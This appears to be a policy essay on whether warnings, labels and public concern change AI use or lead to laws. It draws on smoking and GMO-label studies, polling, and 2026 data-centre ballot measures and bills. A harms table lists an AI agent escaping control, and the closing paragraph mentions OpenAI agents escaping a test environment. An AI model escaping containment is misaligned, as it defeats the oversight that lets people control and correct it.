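A call for a ban has an advantage over a bare warning because it gives people something to ask for. Research on fear appeals suggests that adding a specific demand should make a warning more effective, as long as people think the demand could succeed. A worldwide ban may seem so unlikely that it discourages them, while a smaller request, such as a law on incident reporting, might not. Even committed supporters of a ban therefore have a reason to campaign for modest steps first.

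The Harvard audience did not seem to give up as their estimates of the danger rose. The share who strongly agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority increased from 73% to 85%. But they had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and people can want governments to prioritize a problem while doubting that governments will solve it.

Kendall-Taylor also objects to language that treats AI systems as people. When politicians talk about rogue agents with motives, he argues, the public thinks about catching and punishing the agents instead of regulating the companies that built them. Hou and colleagues tested the effect of such language directly. In the main part of their experiment, they gave 718 people articles about AI that used either humanlike or plainer language. The wording made little or no difference to how far readers held developers responsible, or to most of their other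 opinions. Hou and colleagues point out that repeated exposure over years could still matter. In a single article, though, what campaigners say probably matters more than whether they call the software an agent.

His advice to stress human control also has a limit. People do design AI products, and legislatures can regulate them. But a campaigner who promises that people will always be in control would be reassuring the public about something Yudkowsky and Soares dispute. She could avoid both fatalism and false comfort by saying that people can still decide whether anyone builds superintelligence, but may not be able to control it once it exists.

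## Do warnings and labels change whether people use a technology?

Americans still distrust AI, but they are using it more. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% used chatbots in February, up from 33% in 2024. Pew changed the wording of this question in between, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But its question about ChatGPT stayed the same from 2023 to 2025, and the share who had used it rose from 18% to 34%. About a quarter of adults now use a chatbot every day.

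In the same survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure. In a YouGov (2026) poll that month, 58% of Americans said they trusted AI little or not at all.

At least 12% of adults use chatbots and also think AI is moving too fast, since the shares for each (49% and 63%) add up to 112%. The overlap is probably much larger, because adults under 30 are especially likely both to use AI and to expect it to do harm.

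### Why people use what they distrust

People get the benefits of a chatbot themselves but share many of the harms with everyone else. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. About half of adults don't use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users report this benefit.

Suppose 100 million people each gain $100 a year from using a chatbot, but their combined use costs each of them $150 through lost jobs, higher power bills and other shared harms. Anyone who quits gives up $100 and reduces her own share of the harm by far less than a cent. Each person therefore does better by continuing, although all of them would be $50 better off if everyone stopped. These numbers are illustrative, but a warning might fail for this reason even if everyone believed it, because a perfectly informed user would still choose to continue.

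Some people have little choice about using AI. In Pew's survey, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, but the published results don't show how many wanted to and how many did so because their managers expected it. A student can also disapprove of a chatbot but use it because it is part of a course.

Other people come across AI in products they already had. In the survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Fewer adults use chatbots, so at least 11% read the summaries without using one. Another 10% of adults were not sure whether they had read a summary. A warning can't help these people avoid AI unless the search engine also lets them turn the summaries off.

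### Sixty years of warnings about smoking

The decline in smoking is the best-known success of the awareness approach. In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men. About 42% of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s. By 2025 only 9% did (Stobbe, 2026, *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook*). Adults could legally buy cigarettes throughout, whereas Prohibition outlawed sales of alcohol and soon lost much of its effect.

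Governments also did much more than warn people. Stobbe's list of causes includes cigarette taxes, other price rises, smoking bans, education campaigns and changing attitudes to smoking in public. Pack warnings began in January 1966, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Congress took cigarette advertising off television and radio in 1971.

The timing helps separate these causes. By 1993 about 25% of adults smoked, so roughly half the total fall had already happened. The steepest price rises came later. *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model* puts the inflation-adjusted price of a pack at $1.75 in 1993 and $6.60 in 2019. Most laws against smoking in restaurants and bars came after 2001. Information is the most obvious explanation for much of the early fall, although some taxes and the advertising limits were also introduced in those years.

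Broadcast warnings about smoking provide better evidence. From 1967, the Fairness Doctrine required stations that carried cigarette advertisements to also give airtime to messages against smoking. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7% between 1967 and 1970. When the advertisements went off the air in 1971, stations no longer had to run the warnings, and most of those disappeared too. By 1973, about half of the decline in consumption had reversed. The warnings had apparently discouraged smoking more than the advertisements encouraged it.

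Researchers have also simulated how many Americans would have smoked if policy had stayed as it was in 1965. They estimate that later policies had reduced the smoking rate by almost 55% by 2014. The broadcast warnings and higher prices each account for a reduction of about 24%. Smoke-free laws, treatment to help people quit, and spending on tobacco control each account for a reduction of between 3% and 5.5%.

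Those estimates depend heavily on what the researchers assumed about each policy. The vaping simulation, a related model, assumes that a 10% price rise cuts smoking by 4% among people aged 18 to 24 but only 1% among those aged 35 to 64. Different assumptions would attribute different shares of the effect to each policy. DeCicca, Kenkel and Lovenheim (2022) reviewed the research in *The Economics of Tobacco Regulation* and concluded that there was still substantial debate about how well tobacco regulations work.

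Information probably did a lot to reduce smoking, but the best evidence is for warnings that people saw repeatedly on television. A later campaign, in which former smokers described their illnesses, helped more than a million Americans quit, according to estimates cited by the head of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which promotes such campaigns and so is not a neutral source. Facts alone may not be enough, even when they are widely available. The National Cancer Institute's *Monograph 21* (2020) finds that consumers, especially young ones, underestimate how dangerous tobacco is and tend not to apply the risk to themselves.

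### Pictures on cigarette packs

Randomised trials of pack warnings give cleaner evidence. Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, recruited 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina, who brought in their cigarettes each week for four weeks. For half of them, staff covered the top half of the front and back of each pack with a picture of a health harm and a short text. For the others, staff stuck one of the existing text warnings on the side.

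During the four weeks, 40% of the smokers with pictorial labels tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of those with text labels. At the end, 5.7% of the pictorial group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for at least a week. The smokers reported this themselves, and the trial ended too soon to show how many stayed off cigarettes. The pictorial labels were also larger and more prominent than the text ones, so the pictures may not explain the whole difference.

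The smokers who saw pictures felt more fear, thought about the harms more often and talked more about quitting, but they did not come to think that smoking was more likely to harm them. The labels seem to have worked by repeatedly reminding smokers of harms they already knew about.

Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs*, found no effect on behaviour. They followed 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit, and sold some of them cigarettes in packs with graphic warnings for three months. Those smokers thought about quitting more than smokers with ordinary packs. But by the end, 5.5% of them had stopped for 30 days, compared with 4.7% of those with ordinary packs, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups cut down by about two cigarettes a day.

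The two trials' results are compatible. Strong and colleagues gave graphic packs to fewer than 120 people, far too few to rule out an effect as large as the one Brewer and colleagues found. They also excluded smokers who were ready to quit, who may be the most likely to act on a reminder.

Text warnings seem less effective than graphic ones. In *Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors*, a three-week trial with 1,029 users of small cigars, about 40% of those who saw graphic warnings tried to quit, compared with about 30% of those who saw text warnings and about 30% of those who saw none. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) pooled 37 experiments with 33,613 people and found that pictures outperformed text on 12 of 17 measures, though most of these were reactions and intentions rather than quitting. This is discouraging for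 AI notices, which are nearly always a line of text.

### Vermont's label for modified food

Opponents of labels sometimes fear that labelling will frighten people away from a harmless product. Vermont provided a test of this in July 2016, when it became the only American state to enforce a law requiring companies to label genetically modified food with the words "produced with genetic engineering" or similar. A federal law overrode Vermont's within a month, but labelled packets stayed on the shelves for longer.

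Opposition to genetically modified food fell after the labeling law took effect, according to *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018). The study combined 7,871 answers from surveys in Vermont and the rest of the country, taken before and after the law took effect. The scale runs from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more opposition or concern.

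| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016, after labels | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017, after labels | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Kolodinsky and Lusk's headline result, a 19% fall in opposition, comes from a model that allows Vermont and the rest of the country to follow different trends. Opposition in Vermont was rising before the labels, so the model compares the later surveys with the level it might have reached if the rise had continued. A simple before-and-after comparison with other states gives a fall of 0.28 points, or about 7%.

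Even that may overstate the law's effect. By March 2017, the gap between Vermont and the rest of the country was almost the same as it had been three years earlier. Much of the apparent improvement is a drop from an unusually high figure just before the law took effect. The Vermont surveys also asked about support for genetically modified food, while those elsewhere asked about worry over health hazards.

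The results count against the fear that labels cause alarm. Lusk wrote in *GMO labels* that he had expected mandatory labels to make people more concerned. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that a label may give people a sense of control or increase their trust, though they did not test either explanation. Campaigners who want an AI label to turn people against AI might find that it reassures them instead.

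The evidence on purchases differs from the evidence on attitudes. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues, 2021) used supermarket records to study breakfast cereals and found that Vermont's mandatory GMO label had no detectable effect on demand. Shoppers who wanted to avoid modified ingredients could already look for a voluntary "non-GMO" label, so the mandatory one may have given them little useful information.

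Political debate over GMO labelling changed what people bought. When several states debated labelling laws, local internet searches about genetically modified food rose whether or not the law passed. New non-GMO cereals that reached shops during the peaks of these debates had an average market share of 0.65%, and Adalja and colleagues estimate that it would have been 0.46% without the extra attention. The later journal version, *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects* by Adalja, Liaukonyte and colleagues, also attributes higher sales to the legislative process.

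Those shoppers could switch to another cereal on the same shelf, which is much easier than giving up a chatbot that has no close substitute.

### People who know less about AI are keener to use it

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found in seven studies that people who understand AI less tend to want it more. Most people expect the opposite. When researchers asked 36 executives at a large European insurer which customers they would target for AI products, all of them chose the better informed.

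Researchers measured knowledge with tests of what AI does and how it works. In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a five-point scale from not at all to handing in its work unchanged. Students who got ten more questions right rated their willingness about half a point lower on average.

The strength of the link varied a lot. The last column of the table shows the share of the variation between people that test scores account for, calculated from the statistics that Tully and colleagues report.

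| Participants | What the researchers measured | Share explained by AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use AI for assignments | 5% |
| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months | 8% |
| 1,006 Americans | Preference for AI over a human for five tasks | 10% |
| 1,000 online participants | General interest in AI products | 0.5% |

Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are keener on it because it seems magical to them. A person who doesn't know how a chatbot produces a joke or a sympathetic reply may feel awe, while someone who knows that it works from patterns in its training data is less impressed. When the researchers asked about tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as calculation, better-informed people were keener on AI. This may help explain why Anthropic's engineers, who know a great deal about AI, also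 use it heavily.

The less informed participants were keener on AI, even though they feared its effect on humanity more and thought it less capable. So some people who worry about AI but use it anyway may do both because they find it mysterious.

Tully and colleagues compared people who already knew more about AI with people who knew less, and did not teach anyone, so their results do not prove that teaching people about AI would make them use it less. Careless survey answers could also produce a similar pattern, because someone who answers at random will fail the test and may report using tools he has never opened. This is less likely to explain the student result, which held when the researchers removed people who failed an attention check.

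Companies have a reason to keep AI mysterious. Tully and colleagues suggest marketing it to people who know less about it and emphasising its magic. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) asks where marketers should draw the line between creating excitement and misleading consumers. If seeming magical helps sell AI, accurate education will have to compete with advertising that tries to preserve the mystery.

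### Labels on AI-made content

Several experiments have tested whether labelling content as AI-generated changes how people treat it. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Readers seem to have assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines without human supervision.

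In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and showed the rest no label. The messages shifted opinion by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that shift, to how accurate people thought the message was or to whether they would share it, although nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it.

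The results may conflict because the material differed. Readers can judge a headline by little except its source, but they can judge an argument by its reasons, which are equally good or bad whoever wrote them. If this explanation is right, the labels that the EU now requires could make people warier of a suspicious news item but would do little to counter mass-produced political persuasion. They could also make people distrust accurate work in which AI played a small part.

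### Warnings inside a chatbot

A warning may have more effect when it is about the specific answer a person is reading. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Less personal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

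Such a warning is useful only if it appears on the answers that are likely to be wrong. If a chatbot expressed doubt every time, people couldn't tell unreliable answers from reliable ones, and they would probably learn to ignore the warning. The standard notice at the bottom of many chatbots, which says they can make mistakes, has this weakness.

There is much less evidence on whether warnings reduce the time people spend with chatbots. No published trials seem to have tested whether the reminders that California and New York require from companion chatbots shorten conversations. The smoking trial gives some reason to think they might, even when users already know they are talking to software, because a reminder prompted some smokers to act on a danger they already knew about. But a smoker sees the warning on the pack whenever he reaches for a cigarette, while a reminder every three hours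 may never reach someone who has many short conversations.

The companies could test this cheaply by showing the reminder to a random half of their adult users for three months and comparing how long each half spent chatting and how lonely they felt. Chatting time would be a poor measure by itself, because a lonely person who stops using a chatbot and sees nobody else may be no better off.

### Which harms information can reduce

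Warnings work best when the people who read them are the ones at risk and can avoid the harm. Smokers meet both conditions, though addiction makes quitting hard. Non-smokers in a bar can't avoid other people's smoke by reading the warning on a pack, so governments passed smoke-free laws to protect staff and customers. AI's harms also vary in whether they fall on the user and whether someone who has been warned can avoid them.

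| Harm | Who suffers it | Could they avoid it after a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice from a chatbot | The user | Usually, by checking with a doctor |
| Dependence on a companion chatbot | Mainly the user | Partly, though attachment makes it hard to stop |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | The person who answers the call | Often, by ringing back on a known number |
| Job losses | Workers, including those who never use AI | Rarely |
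| An AI agent that escapes control | Potentially anyone | No |

Good warnings could still affect many people. In Pew's survey, 20% of adults used chatbots for medical advice and 10% for emotional support. If a clearer warning persuaded one in twenty of those seeking medical advice to check an answer they would otherwise have trusted, that would be 1% of American adults, or more than 2.5 million people. The smoking trial's effect on quit attempts was also about one in twenty, though nobody knows whether a chatbot warning would have a similar effect.

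Fraud shows that it matters who gets the information. A grandmother who knows that software can imitate her grandson's voice can hang up and call him, so a public campaign could protect her where a labelling law could not.

To help prevent job losses or a loss of control, informed people would have to change what companies do. One way may be to switch products, as public argument led some of the cereal shoppers to do. A chatbot user worried about loss of control could move to a developer with better safety practices, and would give up little if its model were about as good. But companies also sell AI to businesses and armies, so a developer could lose many worried customers and still train the system they feared.

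## Does public concern turn into legal limits?

Someone who can't avoid a harm by changing her own habits can still vote for a law against it. Campaigners who hope public awareness will lead to restraint are counting on this, and polls suggest that most Americans would back tighter rules. In November 2026 voters imposed limits on data centres by large margins, but Congress has still set no limits on frontier AI.

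### What people say they want

In September, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, while 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) also reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Support for rules in general is even higher, with 91% wanting safety guardrails for AI in a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

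Respondents can agree to guardrails without giving anything up, and the word could cover anything from a label to a ban. In 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, and 80% said yes. This is better evidence than the 91% because the question mentioned a tradeoff. Most respondents also wanted independent experts to run safety tests.

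Support for a ban on superintelligence is harder to measure. In a Future of Life Institute poll published in October 2025, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That total combines people who want a conditional ban with people who want a permanent one. The institute also published the poll in the same month as its Statement on Superintelligence.

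Support for a pause depends on the alternative a poll offers. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans whether they supported a six-month pause, and about six in ten did. In October 2026, a CNBC poll asked people to choose between a pause and letting companies continue while Congress works on regulations. Among supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement, 27% chose the pause and 55% chose to let companies continue, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). MAGA supporters are not typical Americans, so the wording explains only part of the difference, but CNBC's question is closer to the choice legislators face.

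Pew found in 2025 that 76% of Americans thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person made a picture, video or text. These people would probably support labels, though Pew did not ask about a particular law or its drawbacks.

### How the question and the sponsor change the answer

The pollster Alex Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) compares several surveys of how much data centres mattered to voters in the midterm elections of 3 November. The surveys show how much a question's wording can change the result.

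| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | Were AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in your vote for Congress? | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | Were AI data centres crucial? | About 25% |
| TrueDot, half the sample | How much did candidates' positions on data centres influence your vote? | 57% said "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot, other half | Did they influence your vote at all, and if so how much? | 33% reported an influence |
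| TrueDot, most important issue | Which of 15 issues mattered most? | 3% chose data centres |

The comparison between the two halves of TrueDot's sample is the most informative because the firm split the sample at random, so only the wording can explain the 24-percentage-point gap. People who are asked how much something mattered tend to say it mattered at least a little, but many will say it didn't matter if the question first gives them that option. NBC's 56% has a similar weakness. It also looks low next to other answers in the same exit poll, where 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor and 89% said the same of the cost of living.

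Journalists drew opposite conclusions from these numbers. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relied on the exit polls, while the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) that data centres were not among the top issues for most voters. The Associated Press's reading fits more of the evidence.

OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey, and the 3% suits a company that wants to build data centres. On the other side, the advocacy group Climate Power publicised a Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). A month earlier, the AP-NORC poll had found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI. Both results could be accurate, since the exit poll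 concerned data centres in contested places and the AP-NORC poll concerned AI across the whole country. A sponsor can get a useful number without falsifying anything, by choosing the question, the voters and which results to publicise.

### Choosing between kinds of rule

Polls that ask about one policy at a time let people approve of everything. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a study published in July, made them choose. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and picked the better one. The proposals varied at random in three features:

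- whether the aim was safety or innovation;
- whether governments or technology companies were in charge;
- whether the rules were national or international.

Because the features varied at random, the researchers could measure how each one affected a proposal's chance of being chosen. People picked proposals aimed at safety roughly 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation roughly 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. Government control and international rules each raised a proposal's chance by only about 3 points. When people rated proposals one by one, even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the scale.

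The averages don't show the differences between countries. People in five countries preferred international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. An agreement to halt frontier AI would need both the United States and China. The preference for safety was also weakest in China, where it fell just short of statistical significance.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, people who thought AI riskier favoured safety more strongly, and political ideology made no difference. Campaigners could take this as a sign that raising awareness of AI's dangers would increase support for stricter rules among people of any party. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not change anyone's view of the risk, so something else about worried people might explain their choices. They also didn't include a ban, a pause or a label among the options, so their results provide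 little evidence of how far people would go for safety.

### Data centres on the ballot

Opposition to data centres was strong well before the 2026 midterms. In March, Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed building one near their home. By the midterms, big majorities nationally and in every contested Senate state opposed one in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In both the CBS and NBC exit polls, 76% of voters nationally were opposed. Even among Republicans, 62% were opposed in the CBS poll.

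Voters then acted on this concern. Ballotpedia's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side favouring limits won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) gives the same result, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also reports restrictions winning across ten states. Lundry's tracker counted 47 measures that day and 46 wins for restriction. Ballotpedia's total of 47 is for the whole year and includes six earlier votes.

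The measures were less drastic than the score suggests. By Ballotpedia's count, five imposed full bans, 12 imposed partial bans and three, all in Maine, imposed six-month moratoria. Nine were only advisory. About 260,000 people voted on Lundry's 47 measures, well under 1% of a normal midterm turnout, and many of them lived in places where a proposed site had already angered residents. The exit polls are better evidence of what the rest of the country thinks.

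State politicians have also backed limits. New York already had its one-year halt on permits for very large data centers. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to these projects, assessed 34 winning candidates for governor and found that 12 supported bans or moratoria and 32 supported at least some tighter rules. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new approvals. David Crowley, the governor-elect of Wisconsin, opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent attacked him for it.

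### The moratorium bill

A national version has been before Congress since 25 March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centres. It covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it with Sanders.

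The bill is the clearest case of public warnings turning into a legislative proposal. Its findings quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, the 2023 pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. Only one of the 16 findings mentions electricity.

The construction halt would end only when new laws met a long list of conditions and one of them expressly lifted it, so in effect it is a conditional ban. Those laws would have to:

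- require federal approval of AI products before release;
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the industry's wealth with the public;
- ensure that new data centres do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change, receive subsidies or go ahead without the community's consent, and that they create union jobs.

A company that had shown it could control its AI would therefore still have to wait for a settlement on jobs, wages and power. Meanwhile, it could keep training stronger models in its existing data centres, and better algorithms would let it do more with the same chips. The bill would also deal with one weakness of local bans by forbidding the export of AI hardware for use in countries without comparable laws. Hardly any country has such laws, so at first the export ban would cover most of the world.

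The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* that a moratorium would destroy hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and raise costs for families. The bill went to a Senate committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

### What voters objected to

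In the TrueDot survey, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, while 15% named AI's harms, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. OpenAI would presumably prefer complaints about bills to complaints about AI, but independent polling also found concern about bills. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill.

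A Stockton University poll is more revealing, because it asked New Jersey voters about data centres both nationally and closer to home. They split evenly, 40% to 40%, on data centres in the country, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Someone who objects to AI itself has little reason to mind a data centre in her own town more than one in Nevada, so most of the additional local opposition must come from concerns about noise, water, land or bills.

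Concern about AI's harms still plays a part. The 15% who put them first are a large minority, and others may have ranked them second. Some voters were angry mainly about having no say. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said that politicians who weren't listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centres themselves. Concern about AI's effect on the environment has also grown. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reported that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about it, up from 41% a year earlier.

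Lundry concludes that voters were worried about affordability, and that data centres were the part of it they could see and vote against. They could not hold a referendum on grocery prices. Frontier AI is similar, since towns don't get to vote on whether OpenAI may train its next model.

### Stopped or moved

Nobody has a good figure for how much building these limits have prevented. Data Center Watch found that local opponents blocked $18 billion of American data center projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. The tally is old, and it doesn't subtract projects that developers later built elsewhere.

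Tucson's city council rejected an Amazon-linked data centre in August 2025, and opponents of data centres elsewhere cite the decision as a victory. But the developer soon revived the plan on the same land, under county rather than city authority, with a cooling system that would use far less water. The campaign won a meaningful cut in planned water use for a desert city, but no reduction in computing.

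Suppose opponents block ten sites of 100 megawatts each, and developers rebuild eight of them elsewhere a year later. The headline figure would be 1,000 megawatts stopped, but the lasting loss would be 200 megawatts, plus a year's delay on the other 800. To measure the actual loss, researchers would have to follow each rejected project for several years and check what the same developer built in other towns, states and countries.

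### Why Congress has set no limit on frontier AI

The first reason is that few people vote on the issue of AI. A senator who ignores the 64% who think AI is moving too fast loses little if nearly all of them choose a candidate on prices or corruption. Opposition to data centres and fear of losing control of AI can look the same in a poll, but data centres have local opponents who will collect signatures and attend meetings, while fear of losing control is spread thinly across the country.

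Lobbying probably also matters, but its effect is harder to show. AI investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, gave more than $100 million to launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that such groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. Opponents of data centres also had plenty of money. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans on these advertisements by more than three to one. If the industry's money has prevented legal limits, it has more likely done so through private meetings than through election campaigns.

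White House opposition is the clearest obstacle. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and overriding his veto would take two thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats will still face this obstacle when they take control of Congress in January. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that the veto is a reason for Congress to pass only light rules. Democrats could also attach AI provisions to a bill that has to pass every year, which Trump would find harder to veto.

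Democrats' plans so far follow voters' complaints quite closely. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, lists protecting people from higher energy costs among his priorities, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Democrats also plan bills on independent testing of advanced models and on companies' liability for harm, and Greg Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. Voters in the midterms mostly voted on data centers, but Representative Lori Trahan, who is leading the work on testing, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) that they backed AI guardrails.

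The energy bills could satisfy those voters without slowing AI development. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) describes two. The GRID Savings Act would make data centres that demand 150 megawatts or more pay the grid costs they cause. The bipartisan GRID Act would keep new data centres of 20 megawatts or more off the grid. A company with billions to spend could comply by paying the grid costs or generating its own power, and the White House wants to make permits for on-site generation easier to get. Senate Democrats have blocked a weaker bill, which would only have made states consider how to divide the costs, because Schumer thought it "toothless".

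Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. The Hugging Face breach was a small crisis of this kind. Five months later, it has led to bills, hearings and promises, but no federal law.

### Signs of a well-aimed limit

A survey experiment could separate fear of AI from fear of higher bills. Researchers would describe a proposed data centre to several thousand people, randomly varying whether it would train frontier AI or store bank records and films, and whether the operator would have to cover any increase in local power and water costs. If that guarantee removed most of the opposition to both kinds of centre, people were mainly objecting to higher bills. If people offered the guarantee still opposed the AI centre much more than the storage centre, much of the opposition was to AI.

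The 2027 state legislative sessions will provide a second test. Researchers could measure now how many people in each state fear losing control of AI, and record a year later which states passed laws on testing, containing or reporting on frontier models, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act partly do. If states with more fearful residents passed more of these laws, even after allowing for which party governs, public concern would be leading to laws that address it. If those states passed only more moratoria on construction, concern would be leading to limits on the most convenient target instead.

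A simpler check for any single law is to ask what it would have required OpenAI to do differently last July. A rule on electricity rates would not have changed the test its agents escaped from, but a requirement to show an outside inspector that the test environment was sealed might have prevented the escape.
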